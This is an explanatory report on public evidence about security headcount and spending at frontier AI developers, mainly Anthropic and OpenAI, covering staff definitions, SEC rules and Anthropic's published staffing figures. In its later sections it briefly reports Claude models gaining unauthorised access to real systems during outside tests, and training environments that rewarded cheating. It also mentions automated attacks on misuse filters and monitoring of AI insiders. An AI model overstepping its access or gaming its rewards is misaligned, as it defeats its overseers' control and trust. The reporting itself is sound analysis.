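# Security headcount and spending at frontier AI developers: the public evidence

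## What would we need to know, and why is it not published?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral in France. Training such a model takes a great deal of money and computing power, and the result is a set of files that a thief could copy. Developers therefore employ security staff to protect their models, systems, data and premises from theft, sabotage and intrusion. Safety work is separate and concerns how models behave and what people use them for, but it overlaps with security because someone who steals a model can also remove its safeguards.

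No frontier AI developer appears to regularly publish how many people work on its security or how much it spends on security. Outsiders have to rely on job advertisements, securities filings, policies, certificates and occasional remarks by executives. Before using these sources, it helps to know what the security staff protect and what we could learn from a headcount if we had one.

### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

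The asset that gets the most attention is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, which has two aims, to keep the weights out of the wrong hands and to prevent misuse. Weights are files, so a company canIproved defend them by restricting where they are stored. But a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected developers to move them back into data centres.

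Training methods are harder to secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research institute RAND, covers the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are scattered across source code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. The study lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories. Firewalls can't protect what researchers remember, so protecting methods takes staff who vet employees and limit who knows what, as well as staff who configure servers.

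Developers also have to protect customer data, meaning the conversations, code and documents that users send to a model, and the clusters of specialised chips on which they train and run their systems. An intruder in a cluster could do as much harm by altering a model during training as by stealing it, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's public list of safety and security goals, lists sabotage and manipulation alongside theft. In October 2026 the company added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own. A developer that moves from rented to owned buildings becomes responsible for gates and guards that another company used to pay for.

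The attackers range from criminals looking for easy money to patient state agencies with large staffs. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to strengthen the weaker ones. Some attackers are insiders, and Anthropic's plans for monitoring its internal work cover suspicious behaviour by insiders "both human and AI". Until recently, few security departments had to staff for AI insiders.

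RAND also supplies the usual scale for measuring security. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops professional hackers who put moderate effort into any one target. SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 stops the standard operations of the most capable hacking institutions, mostly state agencies. SL5 stops the best of those institutions even when the theft is a top priority for them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres, says such attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public.

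### People, money and protection

People usually ask about security at AI companies as if there were one quantity to find. There are three, and they come apart.

The natural unit for headcount is the full-time equivalent (FTE), so two engineers who each spend half their week on security count as one FTE. Spending includes the loaded cost of staff (their yearly salary, equity, benefits and overheads), as well as contractors, software, special hardware and buildings. The people and money are meant to provide protection, which RAND's levels describe by the kind of attacker the defences would stop.

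Suppose two developers each employ 100 security staff and spend $80 million a year on security. The first lets several hundred researchers keep copies of the weights on their own machines, while the second keeps the weights in two data centres and lets nobody copy them out. Headcount and spending figures would not show that a competent criminal group could steal the weights far more easily from the first, where one careless researcher is enough. Doubling the first company's security team might not make it as secure as the second, whereas restricting where the weights are kept would remove much of the difference at little direct cost.

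The decision still slows research, because researchers cannot copy weights freely, and security budgets do not include that lost time. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments with extreme security practices, and it reported that most of the effort had gone into running real workloads there to measure how much productivity would be lost. A company could spend modestly on its security department while giving up a lot of research time for security, and an outsider could not detect that loss by counting security staff.

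Anthropic also writes that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". If that is right, protection depends mostly on the weakest part of the system, while headcount and spending are totals across all parts. Hiring ten more people for a part that was already strong raises both totals but may add no protection. This is a simplification, since defenders also build in layers so that one failure does not expose the whole system, but it explains why a company with a large security budget can still have a bad breach.

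Automation weakens the link further. Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters with human testers to whom it had paid bounties for the same work between April and September 2026. Across 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in one. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The test covered misuse filters rather than theft, and Anthropic was evaluating its own work, so the results don't support a ratio of automated to human performance for core security. But if automation helps similarly in finding network weaknesses, a security team of 100 could do more in 2026 than in 2023.

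A headcount is still useful because some tasks require a minimum number of people. Having one person watch for intrusions at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 full-time employees at 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays and illness, the number is about five in practice. A developer with three security employees therefore can't be running its own round-the-clock human watch. It must be using a contractor, relying on software, or leaving some hours uncovered. Headcount and spending figures are better for ruling out claims of this kind than for confirming that a company is secure.

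### Why companies stay silent

The reason companies give most readily is that disclosure helps attackers. Anthropic publishes its roadmap with redactions, saying it wants to protect sensitive intellectual property and avoid telling threat actors too much about its current defences. The full version goes to every full-time employee, the board and the trust that helps govern the company. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, wrote its 2023 rule on cybersecurity disclosure, it agreed that extensive public detail about a company's defences could help attackers, and it cut several items from its draft for that reason.

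The argument that disclosure would help attackers is strong for a description of which systems a company monitors and how. It is much weaker for a single total, because an intruder who knows that a developer employs 150 security staff still doesn't know where its defences are weak. The case for withholding even the total is strongest for companies with small security teams. One commenter warned the SEC that attackers may target companies whose security programmes look unsophisticated, and a very low headcount would give that impression.

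Competition is a second motive, though the evidence for it is thinner. The intellectual property that Anthropic redacts is a commercial secret as well as a security one. Rivals could use a breakdown of staff by team to see where a developer puts its effort, and recruiters could use it to see how large each team is. The first company to publish would also face critics who think its number too small, with no peers' figures for comparison. These incentives are plausible, but no developer has given them as its reasons for not publishing.

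### What the law requires

A duty to publish could override all of this, and the obvious place to look for one is the US securities rule on cybersecurity disclosure, which has applied to annual reports since 2023. Its core is Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must tell investors. Under eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations, a company must describe its processes for assessing, identifying and managing material risks from cybersecurity threats. The description should cover whether these processes are part of its general risk management, whether it uses outside assessors, consultants or auditors, and whether it has processes for risks from suppliers. The company must also describe whether cybersecurity risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. On governance, it must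 describe how the board oversees these risks, which managers or committees are responsible for them, what expertise they have, and whether they report to the board.

Item 106 does not require a company to disclose a headcount or a budget, and a company can address every one of these points without giving a number. The companion rule on incidents does not require those figures either. It requires a company to report an incident's nature, scope, timing and impact within four business days of judging the incident material.

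The SEC's draft rule would have required companies to say whether they considered cybersecurity risk in financial planning and capital allocation. That was about as close as the SEC came to asking about budgets, and it left the item out of the final list of disclosures. Several commenters wanted companies to quantify their exposure, and one wanted measurable standards but didn't specify any. The SEC replied that nobody had identified a metric suitable for mandatory disclosure, and that companies were free to publish their own. It also rejected a proposal to require disclosure of staff training. It thought investors should know how much security work a company does in-house and how much it outsources, but it only required companies to say whether they use outside firms, not to name them or describe their services.

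Securities law could in principle also require a company to disclose its security budget, if the amount were material. The courts define information as material when there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Under guidance from 2011, companies might need to cover cybersecurity in their discussion of financial results, and a large enough security bill would in principle have to appear there. But for a company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on computing, a security budget in the hundreds of millions might well not be material. Item 101 of Regulation S-K does call for the number of employees where that is material, but only for the company as a whole, not by department.

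The rule also covers only some developers. It applies to companies that report to the SEC, including Google's parent, Alphabet, but Alphabet's filing describes the whole conglomerate rather than its AI laboratory. Foreign companies with American listings, such as Alibaba, face parallel requirements. Private developers have no duty under Item 106. The item also does not apply to the registration statement a company files to sell shares to the public. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had recommended including these statements because companies about to list may face heightened risk, but the SEC declined in order to limit the burden. Companies filing them must still consider whether their cybersecurity risks are material enough to mention.

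The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview* surveyed the large American companies in the S&P 100 index. It found that 40% largely repeated the regulation's language when describing whether cyber risks had materially affected them.

The pressure in 2026 has been towards less disclosure. Five banking and securities associations asked the SEC in April to rescind both Item 106 and the incident rule (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). Bank groups were still pressing to drop the incident rule in June (Pape, 2026, *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*), and Item 106 was still in the code in the middle of that month. In November the SEC proposed to cut the executives whose pay a company must publish from five, in most cases, to the chief executive and the finance chief (WilmerHale, 2026, *SEC Proposes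 Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements*). A head of security was already unlikely to be among the five, and the proposal would rule it out. Repealing Item 106 would remove descriptions of who is in charge of security and how the board oversees it, but no headcounts, because companies don't publish them under that rule.

That leaves indirect evidence, and each kind bears on a different quantity.

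| Kind of evidence | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | People or money at one date | The company picks the definition and the moment |
| Job postings and staff profiles | Open posts; a rough count of people | Postings are not hires, and some security staff keep no public profile |
| Securities filings | Who is responsible; company-wide staff and spending | No separate line for security |
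| Safety frameworks | The protection a company intends to reach | A commitment is not a result |
| Appointments | Seniority and timing of investment | One hire reveals little about the team below |
| Certifications | Whether an auditor found certain controls in place | Small and large teams can both pass |
| Former employees' accounts and incidents | Failures of protection | Partial, and sometimes partisan |
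| Outside estimates | The effort a given level of protection would take | Expert judgement, without company records |

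## Who counts as security staff at an AI developer?

A security headcount depends on who is included. A hypothetical AI developer with 5,000 employees could truthfully report that 150 of them work on security, or that 750 do. Four definitions of "security staff" cover most uses of the term, and each broader definition includes everyone counted under the narrower ones.

The core count covers only employees in the department under the head of security or chief information security officer. They look for intruders, test the company's software for flaws and control access to the model weights. The invented firm has 150 of them, or 3% of its staff.

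The corporate count adds 100 people who provide the protection any large business needs. Thirty work in compliance and gather the evidence that auditors and customers ask for, 50 work in corporate IT and look after laptops and accounts, and 20 work in physical security. This brings the total to 250, or 5%. These jobs matter partly because some attacks don't involve servers. Carter (2026), in *OpenAI worker terminated after recording device found at company*, reported the arrest of an OpenAI worker after a recording device turned up in an executive meeting room. Encrypting the weights doesn't stop someone from recording a meeting, so somebody has to search rooms and check who has been in them. A count of the core team may leave that person out.

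The engineering count adds people elsewhere in the company who do security-adjacent work, such as an infrastructure engineer who builds the system that controls which files each researcher can open. The firm has 200 such people, which brings the total to 450, or 9%. Companies have the most freedom in deciding whom to include in this group, and Anthropic has used the term "security-adjacent" when giving percentages for its own staff.

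The all-in count also includes the 300 people who stop customers from misusing the models, for a total of 750, or 15%. Ascott (2026), in *What Can The Disaster-Focused Roles AI Companies Are Hiring For Tell Us*, gives two examples of such jobs: a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives at Anthropic, and a researcher on frontier biological and chemical risks at OpenAI. People in these jobs work on what a model will help users do, and may never handle security problems such as stolen passwords.

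| Count | Whom it adds | People added | Total | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | The department under the head of security | 150 | 150 | 3% |
| Corporate | Compliance, corporate IT, physical security | 100 | 250 | 5% |
| Engineering | Engineers elsewhere doing security-adjacent work | 200 | 450 | 9% |
| All-in | Staff who stop misuse of the models | 300 | 750 | 15% |

The engineering count is probably the most informative for judging whether a developer can protect its weights from theft, because it includes the people who build the access controls, whichever part of the company they work in. It is also the hardest to reproduce from outside. The core count follows the organisation chart, so an outsider has some chance of estimating it from job titles. The all-in count is the least useful for judging protection against theft, since 300 of its 750 people work on something else.

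The table counts people. Counting full-time equivalents instead would lower the engineering count. If the 200 engineers doing security-adjacent work each spend half their week on it, they amount to 100 full-time equivalents, and the engineering count falls from 450 to 350, or from 9% to 7%. A company that wants a large number can count everyone who ever works on security, which at a software company is nearly every engineer. Readers should therefore ask how much of a person's time had to go to security for that person to be counted, and at least half would be a reasonable threshold.

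The share also depends on who else the company employs, so a falling percentage is weak evidence that a company has neglected security. If the invented firm hired 1,000 salespeople and 15 security engineers, its core team would grow by a tenth but fall from 3% to 2.7% of staff. Something like this may be happening in practice, since the research group Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles within a year.

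### What Anthropic and OpenAI put under "security"

Recruiting material shows where companies draw these lines, because candidates need to know which team they would join. The most detailed list of teams is in a guide for security engineering candidates that carries Anthropic's name. The guide is weaker evidence than an official posting because it has no date and is on a general web-hosting service rather than Anthropic's own site. Its account of interview stages and benefits is consistent with a real recruiting document, but someone could have copied those details or left the page up after a reorganisation.

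The guide describes nine teams. Application Security reviews designs and code before release and runs the programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Developer Security protects code from tampering between an engineer's editor and a running system. Secure Frameworks writes shared libraries, for encryption and similar tasks, that other engineers can use without being security experts. Infrastructure Security looks after cloud accounts, networks and computing clusters. Identity and Secrets controls which people and which AI agents can reach model weights, customer data and training data. Two teams handle hardware and operating systems, beginning with the firmware that starts a machine. Of the two detection teams, one builds the platform that collects and searches security records, and the other investigates incidents, including those involving suspected insiders.

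The guide also has headings for compliance and "IT & Corporate", but doesn't describe them. If the guide is accurate, Anthropic's security department already contains most of what the corporate count adds. This matters for comparisons because moving compliance and IT staff under the head of security would raise the invented firm's core team from 150 to 230, or from 3% to 4.6%, without changing anyone's work. The guide has no heading for guards or for teams that police misuse of Claude, so Anthropic presumably places those people elsewhere.

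Whether access management staff count as security staff also depends on how a company is organized. The guide puts access management inside the security department, with Identity and Secrets. If a company left it with its infrastructure engineers, the same people doing the same work would appear only in the engineering count.

OpenAI's official job postings reveal less about team structure than the Anthropic guide, but they are a more authoritative source. *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes a Security team that protects the company's technology, people and products. Within it, Infrastructure Security covers clusters of specialised chips, several clouds, data centres, networks, storage, firmware, and access to model weights and user data. Its projects include secret management and machine identity, meaning the credentials one program uses to prove its identity to another.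 This one OpenAI team does work that the Anthropic guide divides among at least three, so counting team names would make Anthropic's department look larger without good reason.

A second posting, OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead*, gives one of the few hints about size. The lead will manage "several small teams" of senior engineers who cover the collection of system records, the response to intrusions, and intelligence about attackers. OpenAI plans to expand these teams in proportion to its computing and its product ambitions. That rule is sensible, and it is another reason to distrust percentages of staff. If computing grows faster than the workforce, a security team that keeps a constant share of employees grows too slowly by OpenAI's own standard.

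The same posting names the groups that the lead will work with, including Product Security, Enterprise Security and IT. The first two are presumably part of the Security organisation. Listing IT separately suggests that OpenAI's IT staff are outside it, although a list of partners in a job advertisement is weak evidence of how a company is organised. If so, comparing the two companies' security departments by headcount would overstate the relative size of Anthropic's, because only Anthropic's total would include IT staff.

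### Contractors, cloud providers, security products and AI agents

Contractors, such as guards from an agency, can do the same job as employees but appear in none of the four counts. A round-the-clock post takes about five people, so ten guarded posts across a few data centres would take about 50. If the invented firm used agency guards for these posts and then hired them directly, its corporate count would rise from 250 to 300, even though the same people were doing the same work. The cleanest treatment is to leave contractors out of the headcount, report their full-time equivalents separately, and include their fees in spending. Full-time equivalents can't be calculated for outsiders who find flaws for a reward, because the company pays for each flaw and doesn't know how many hours it took to find.

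Cloud providers' staff are harder to classify. OpenAI asks its infrastructure candidates to know clouds such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, and the Anthropic guide names Google's and Amazon's. The provider's employees guard the buildings and maintain the software that keeps customers' data separate. Their work protects the developer, but it also protects thousands of other customers, and any way of dividing it among them would be arbitrary. It is better to leave these employees out of the count but remember that they exist, particularly when comparing companies. Google builds models and runs a cloud, so the people guarding its data centres are on the same payroll as its AI researchers. As Anthropic builds more data centres of its own, its count will probably rise for the same reason.

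Some security experts at AI developers work mainly to protect other people. In *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, an issue of his security newsletter tl;dr sec, Clint Gibler announced that he had joined OpenAI to lead its "Cyber efforts". He works alongside Mike Aiello, a former chief information security officer of Goldman Sachs. Anyone counting security staff from professional profiles would include both. But Gibler describes their purpose as securing the world's software, and he writes that OpenAI has easily spent millions of dollars on securing open-source projects and critical infrastructure. Some of that work may protect OpenAI too, since it presumably runs open-source software. But it mainly benefits outsiders, so neither the staff nor the spending belongs in an estimate of how well OpenAI guards its own systems.

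Staff who study attackers are similarly hard to classify. tl;dr sec also describes an analysis by three Anthropic employees of 832 accounts that the company had banned for using Claude in cyber operations. They sorted 13,873 malicious actions by technique and found that what distinguished the most dangerous users was letting AI agents run whole attacks, rather than technical sophistication. Many companies would call this work threat intelligence. OpenAI's detection posting also lists a threat intelligence function, but its job is to stay ahead of people attacking OpenAI. The Anthropic analysts studied people who used the company's product to attack others, so they belong in the all-in count but not the core count, even if their job titles match.

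Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) warn in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that methods based on occupations or skills can overestimate the size of the AI workforce, because they don't separate people who build AI from those who use AI tools in other jobs and those whose tasks AI may change. A search for security skills at an AI developer will similarly mix people who protect the company with people who make security products, so it will probably overestimate the number of security staff.

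AI agents also complicate the count. According to the candidate guide, Anthropic uses Claude in a platform that covers work from writing detection rules to responding to incidents. OpenAI wants its head of detection to use the company's own models as fully as possible. Converting this work into an equivalent number of staff would measure output, and adding the result to a headcount would make the headcount meaningless. An agent that checks 2,000 alerts a day matches the output of 20 analysts who check 100 each, but a company without the agent would probably have left most of the alerts unread instead of hiring 20 analysts.

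Agents should be counted under spending, as a computing cost, rather than as staff. That cost may be hard to identify, because a developer running its own model on its own chips doesn't have to charge its security department for the use. Agents also create work for people. Anthropic's Identity and Secrets team has to decide what an agent may access during hours of unattended research, and OpenAI's detection lead has to plan for agents operating across the company's infrastructure. It isn't clear whether agents will make security departments smaller or larger.

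### Why counts of safety staff do not answer the question

Two headcounts from the first half of 2026 cover safety staff at the leading developers, though they could be mistaken for counts of security staff. In March, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

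Olson called her count a rough estimate, and Mentat points out that it doesn't define a safety role. Alignment research, adversarial testing of models, trust and safety, and policy could all qualify. The average also hides a wide spread, from about 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. If those figures are right, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had roughly 170 between them. Nothing in the tally suggests that it includes the engineers who defend networks and clusters. The 3.4% figure happens to be close to the invented firm's core security share of 3%, so people could easily confuse the two when discussing whether AI companies spend enough on "safety and security".

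The other number comes from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) describes the central dispute as whether either Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who leads the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, an item in The Verge's running coverage of the trial.

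Kolter's testimony as a director is better evidence than a columnist's tally, though OpenAI had good reason to prefer a broad definition in a trial about trust. His list of teams is the more useful part of the testimony. Safety systems works on guardrails and evaluations, and preparedness handles the company's framework for severe risks. Alignment helps train models to follow human values, and model policy writes the document on how models should behave. Other teams carry out investigations. Kolter added that other groups continued some of the research from the superalignment and artificial general intelligence readiness teams, which OpenAI had controversially dissolved. The list does not include Infrastructure Security or the detection teams from the job postings.

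The committee's name can lead readers to confuse safety with security, and so can the way people talk about its work. In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter referred to "safety and security issues" together. Grouping them is natural for someone who oversees both, but it is a poor basis for counting security staff.

Even as a count of safety staff, the figure of 200 depends heavily on who is included. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* gives a total more than 13 times the 15 full-time equivalents reported in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which put Google DeepMind at 30. A year of hiring may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from a difference in scope. The 2025 analysis covered only technical safety work, while Kolter also included the people who write behaviour rules and run guardrails.

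Kolter's figure can't serve as a minimum or a maximum for security staff either, because the two groups only partly overlap. His guardrail builders, and perhaps his investigators, would fall within the all-in security count, since they help to stop misuse. Most of his alignment researchers would fall outside it, and his 200 excludes the core security team. Adding a safety count to an all-in security count would also count some people twice. Suppose the invented firm has 400 safety staff, of whom 300 are the misuse specialists already in its all-in count of 750. Adding 400 to 750 gives 1,150 people working on safety or security, but the firm employs only 850 such people.

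## What have the companies themselves said in numbers?

Anthropic has given at least three figures for the people who protect its systems. In May 2024 it gave the share of its staff doing this work, in October 2024 the share it expected to need, and in August 2026 the number of engineers it had moved to this work for a few months. None of these is a count of its security department, and they don't show a trend because each measures something different.

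| Published | Anthropic's wording | What it measures | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "around 8% of all Anthropic employees" | People then working on "security-adjacent areas" | All employees; no total given |
| October 2024 | "roughly 5-10% of employees" | People it expected to need for one security standard | All employees; no total given |
| 31 August 2026 | "Roughly 150 product engineers" | People it moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy | Nothing; it is a plain count |

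### The 8% figure of May 2024

Anthropic published its first figure shortly before the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies. The figure appeared in an account of what the company had learned from the first eight months of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote that building up the security programme had taken "a surge of effort" and that "around 8% of all Anthropic employees are now working on security-adjacent areas". It expected the share to grow as models became more valuable to attackers.

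The 8% has a clear denominator, but it is unclear who counts as "security-adjacent". The figure probably covers the security department plus engineers elsewhere who do related work, because the sentence is about the effort that the security programme required, and it would be odd to omit the people who run the programme. That makes it closest to the engineering count described earlier. A stricter but less likely reading would exclude the security department, in which case the true total would be higher than 8%. In the invented firm of 5,000 people, the engineering count was 9% of staff and the core department 3%. If Anthropic was built like that firm, anyone who took 8% for the size of its security department would have overstated it nearly threefold.

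The 8% "working on" security may also include people who did so only part-time. If everyone in the 8% spent at least half their time on security, the effort was equivalent to 4% to 8% of staff working on it full-time. If Anthropic counted people who spent only a day a week on it, the full-time equivalent could be below 4%.

Anthropic did not say whether the 8% includes people who work on preventing misuse. It probably doesn't, because the figure appears in a passage about defending against theft. But Anthropic's security, alignment and trust-and-safety teams were preparing together for a new standard that covered both theft of the weights and misuse of the products.

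The changes Anthropic described affect tools that other teams own, which helps to explain why so many of these people would work outside the security department. Anthropic considered an insider's compromised device the most serious route of attack. Its main answer was to give employees temporary access with the fewest permissions they needed, and to require more than one person to authorise it. It expected the new standard to change every aspect of employees' daily work, and its security team spent a lot of time with researchers to keep the controls from slowing them down.

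The 8% figure is the best of the three for estimating Anthropic's ongoing security effort, because it covers people already doing the work. But Anthropic chose the definition when it had reason to show that it took its policy seriously, and the figure is now two and a half years old.

### The 5–10% expectation

The second figure appears in version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, but it is older than that. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) gave no staffing share, but listed "funding for substantial capacity", practice attacks on its own systems, and staff who had handled real incidents among the things that should contribute to security.

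Anthropic first gave this percentage in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 15 October 2024. It expected its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". Anthropic planned this standard for models that could, for example, significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The sentence is unchanged in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (March 2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025).

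This wording is more precise than that of the 8% figure. It covers both security and security-adjacent work, so the department itself counts, and "dedicated" suggests people who spend most or all of their time on security. The policy also had a separate standard for preventing misuse, so the people who do that work are presumably not part of the 5–10%. The engineering count is again the nearest match, and it would put the invented firm within the range, at 9%, or 7% in full-time equivalents. The firm's core department alone would be below the range, at 3%.

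The policy required Anthropic to invest "sufficient resources in security", and the percentage range was Anthropic's guess at what that would take rather than a quota. A company with 4% of its staff on security could still argue that it had done enough. Version 2.0 also made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive, replacing specific safeguards with the results they should achieve, so it is a little surprising that the same revision added a staffing number. Anthropic's summary of the most notable changes doesn't mention the number, which suggests that the company did not regard it as an important commitment.

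Still, to apply the ASL-3 standard to a model, Anthropic had to write a report explaining how it met the criteria, including the one on resources, and get approval from its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. A share far below 5% would have been awkward to defend in that report, so Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 protections in 2025 is weak evidence that its share was in or near the range at the time.

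Anthropic didn't explain how it arrived at 5–10%. Five months earlier it had reported 8%, which is near the middle of that range, so the simplest explanation is that it looked at its own staffing and allowed some room on either side. If so, the range doesn't independently confirm that 8% was about right.

In May 2024 Anthropic expected the share of its staff working on security to rise above 8%, yet by October it thought that as little as 5% might be enough for a standard it was still working towards. The reason for the difference isn't clear from the public statements. The 8% may have included people with looser ties to security than "dedicated" implies, or Anthropic may have expected to hire so many people for other jobs that the share would fall even as the security team grew.

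### What the ASL-3 standard was meant to stop

A staffing share is only useful if we know which attackers the staff are supposed to keep out. Under version 2.2, the ASL-3 standard was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with known techniques.

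Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, whether by developing a new chain of attacks or by recruiting an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks on unreported flaws. It reasoned that the models in question would not add much to the harm such groups could already do.

While the staffing range was in force, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders its security policy covered. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded every "sophisticated" insider, defined as anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access to them. This left only employees without such access covered. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using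 a model without effective safeguards, which a successful jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft.

Whatever the merits of that argument, the change removed a difficult part of the job, yet Anthropic still expected 5–10%. This suggests Anthropic had not based the range on a list of attackers and the staff needed to stop each one. The range could also be wide enough to absorb the change, since in a firm of 5,000 people it runs from 250 to 500.

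SL3 on RAND's scale, which is roughly comparable to ASL-3, should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. ASL-3 covered much the same outside attackers, but from May 2025 it left out the insiders best placed to take the weights. Anthropic therefore expected to need 5–10% of staff for protection at around SL3 or somewhat below it. ASL-3 explicitly excluded determined state agencies, so people who quote the figure as the share of staff needed to keep one out are misapplying it.

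### The range disappeared in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, was a complete rewrite that dropped the staffing expectation. Anthropic said it had found specific lists of controls too rigid for future levels of AI capability. It preferred to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the risks of its systems, and which attackers that argument should cover. It gave no separate reason for dropping the percentage, which seems to have been removed along with the list that contained it.

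Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, gives no share of staff working on security, and its record of the intervening revisions doesn't mention restoring one. The policy does require Anthropic to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, but this is not a security headcount, since most of those employees may have nothing to do with security.

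Anthropic's current policy therefore no longer includes the 5–10% figure. The deletion doesn't show that Anthropic cut its security staff, and the company still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. But outsiders lost a benchmark. Until February 2026, if Anthropic had published a share of 3%, they could have asked why it was below the company's own expectation.

### The 150 engineers of spring 2026

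The third figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. The post mainly sets out the company's response to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. Anthropic had reported three such incidents on 30 July, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another on 4 August. The post also describes a hardening effort that began months before the incidents.

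In early April its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that the usual access controls and monitoring weren't built for, and the company was adding new infrastructure quickly. The team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, when necessary.

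Anthropic wrote that roughly "150 product engineers were redirected to security, reliability, and privacy". Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer.

The 150 engineers covered security, privacy and reliability, and Anthropic didn't say how many worked on each. Reliability mostly means keeping services running, which isn't security in the sense used here. Privacy overlaps with security where it means protecting customers' data from intruders, but it also includes things like how long a company keeps that data. An even split would put about 50 engineers on security, but the actual number could be well above or below that.

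The figure of 150 also understates the number of people in the whole effort, because it leaves out the researchers and the security team itself. It therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of extra people who worked on security.

The engineers' total time is easier to bound. If all 150 stayed for two to three months that spring, they put in 25 to 38 person-years across the three jobs, equivalent to at most 38 permanent employees over a full year. Only some of that time went to security. Adding 150 to an estimate of Anthropic's permanent security staff would therefore greatly overstate it.

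The effort also shows how much a staffing share can depend on the date. If the invented firm did the same thing and counted all 150 people as security staff, its engineering count would rise from 450 to 600, or from 9% to 12% of staff. If it counted only a third of them, the share would be 10%. The share would return to about 9% by the summer, so an executive could truthfully give a much higher figure in May than in July.

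Much of what Anthropic reported from the effort should outlast the reassignments. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to copy weights out, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired old configurations, tightened the isolated environments in which its workloads run, and extended its monitoring of individual machines. Maintaining these controls and handling requests for exceptions takes fewer people than building them.

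Anthropic described another large effort that also began in April, and the two are easy to confuse. For about a month, it froze changes to the environments in which it trains models by trial and error, so that teams could repair tasks that rewarded cheating or didn't work. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. This effort was mainly safety work, and Anthropic gave no staff number for it.

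### How a trade report changed the figure

Within days, ITPro reported in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that Anthropic "is seconding 150 product engineers to focus primarily on security". The article left out reliability and privacy, as well as the word "roughly" before 150. It also wrongly used the present tense, since Anthropic had moved the engineers in the spring and most teams had met the criteria for going back by early summer.

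Anthropic said that most of the hardening came before the July incidents, and that its internal security had not contributed to the incidents it reported on 30 July, which happened in an outside company's test environment. But ITPro listed the secondment among the changes Anthropic was making after the July incidents, so a reader would naturally conclude that Anthropic had responded to a security failure by adding 150 people to its security staff in September.

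An estimate that relies on press coverage could count the same 150 people twice, once as a temporary effort in April and again as new security staff in September. Other outlets may well repeat the shorter version, but their agreement would not be additional evidence, because every version goes back to one sentence in Anthropic's post.

### A delay measured in weeks

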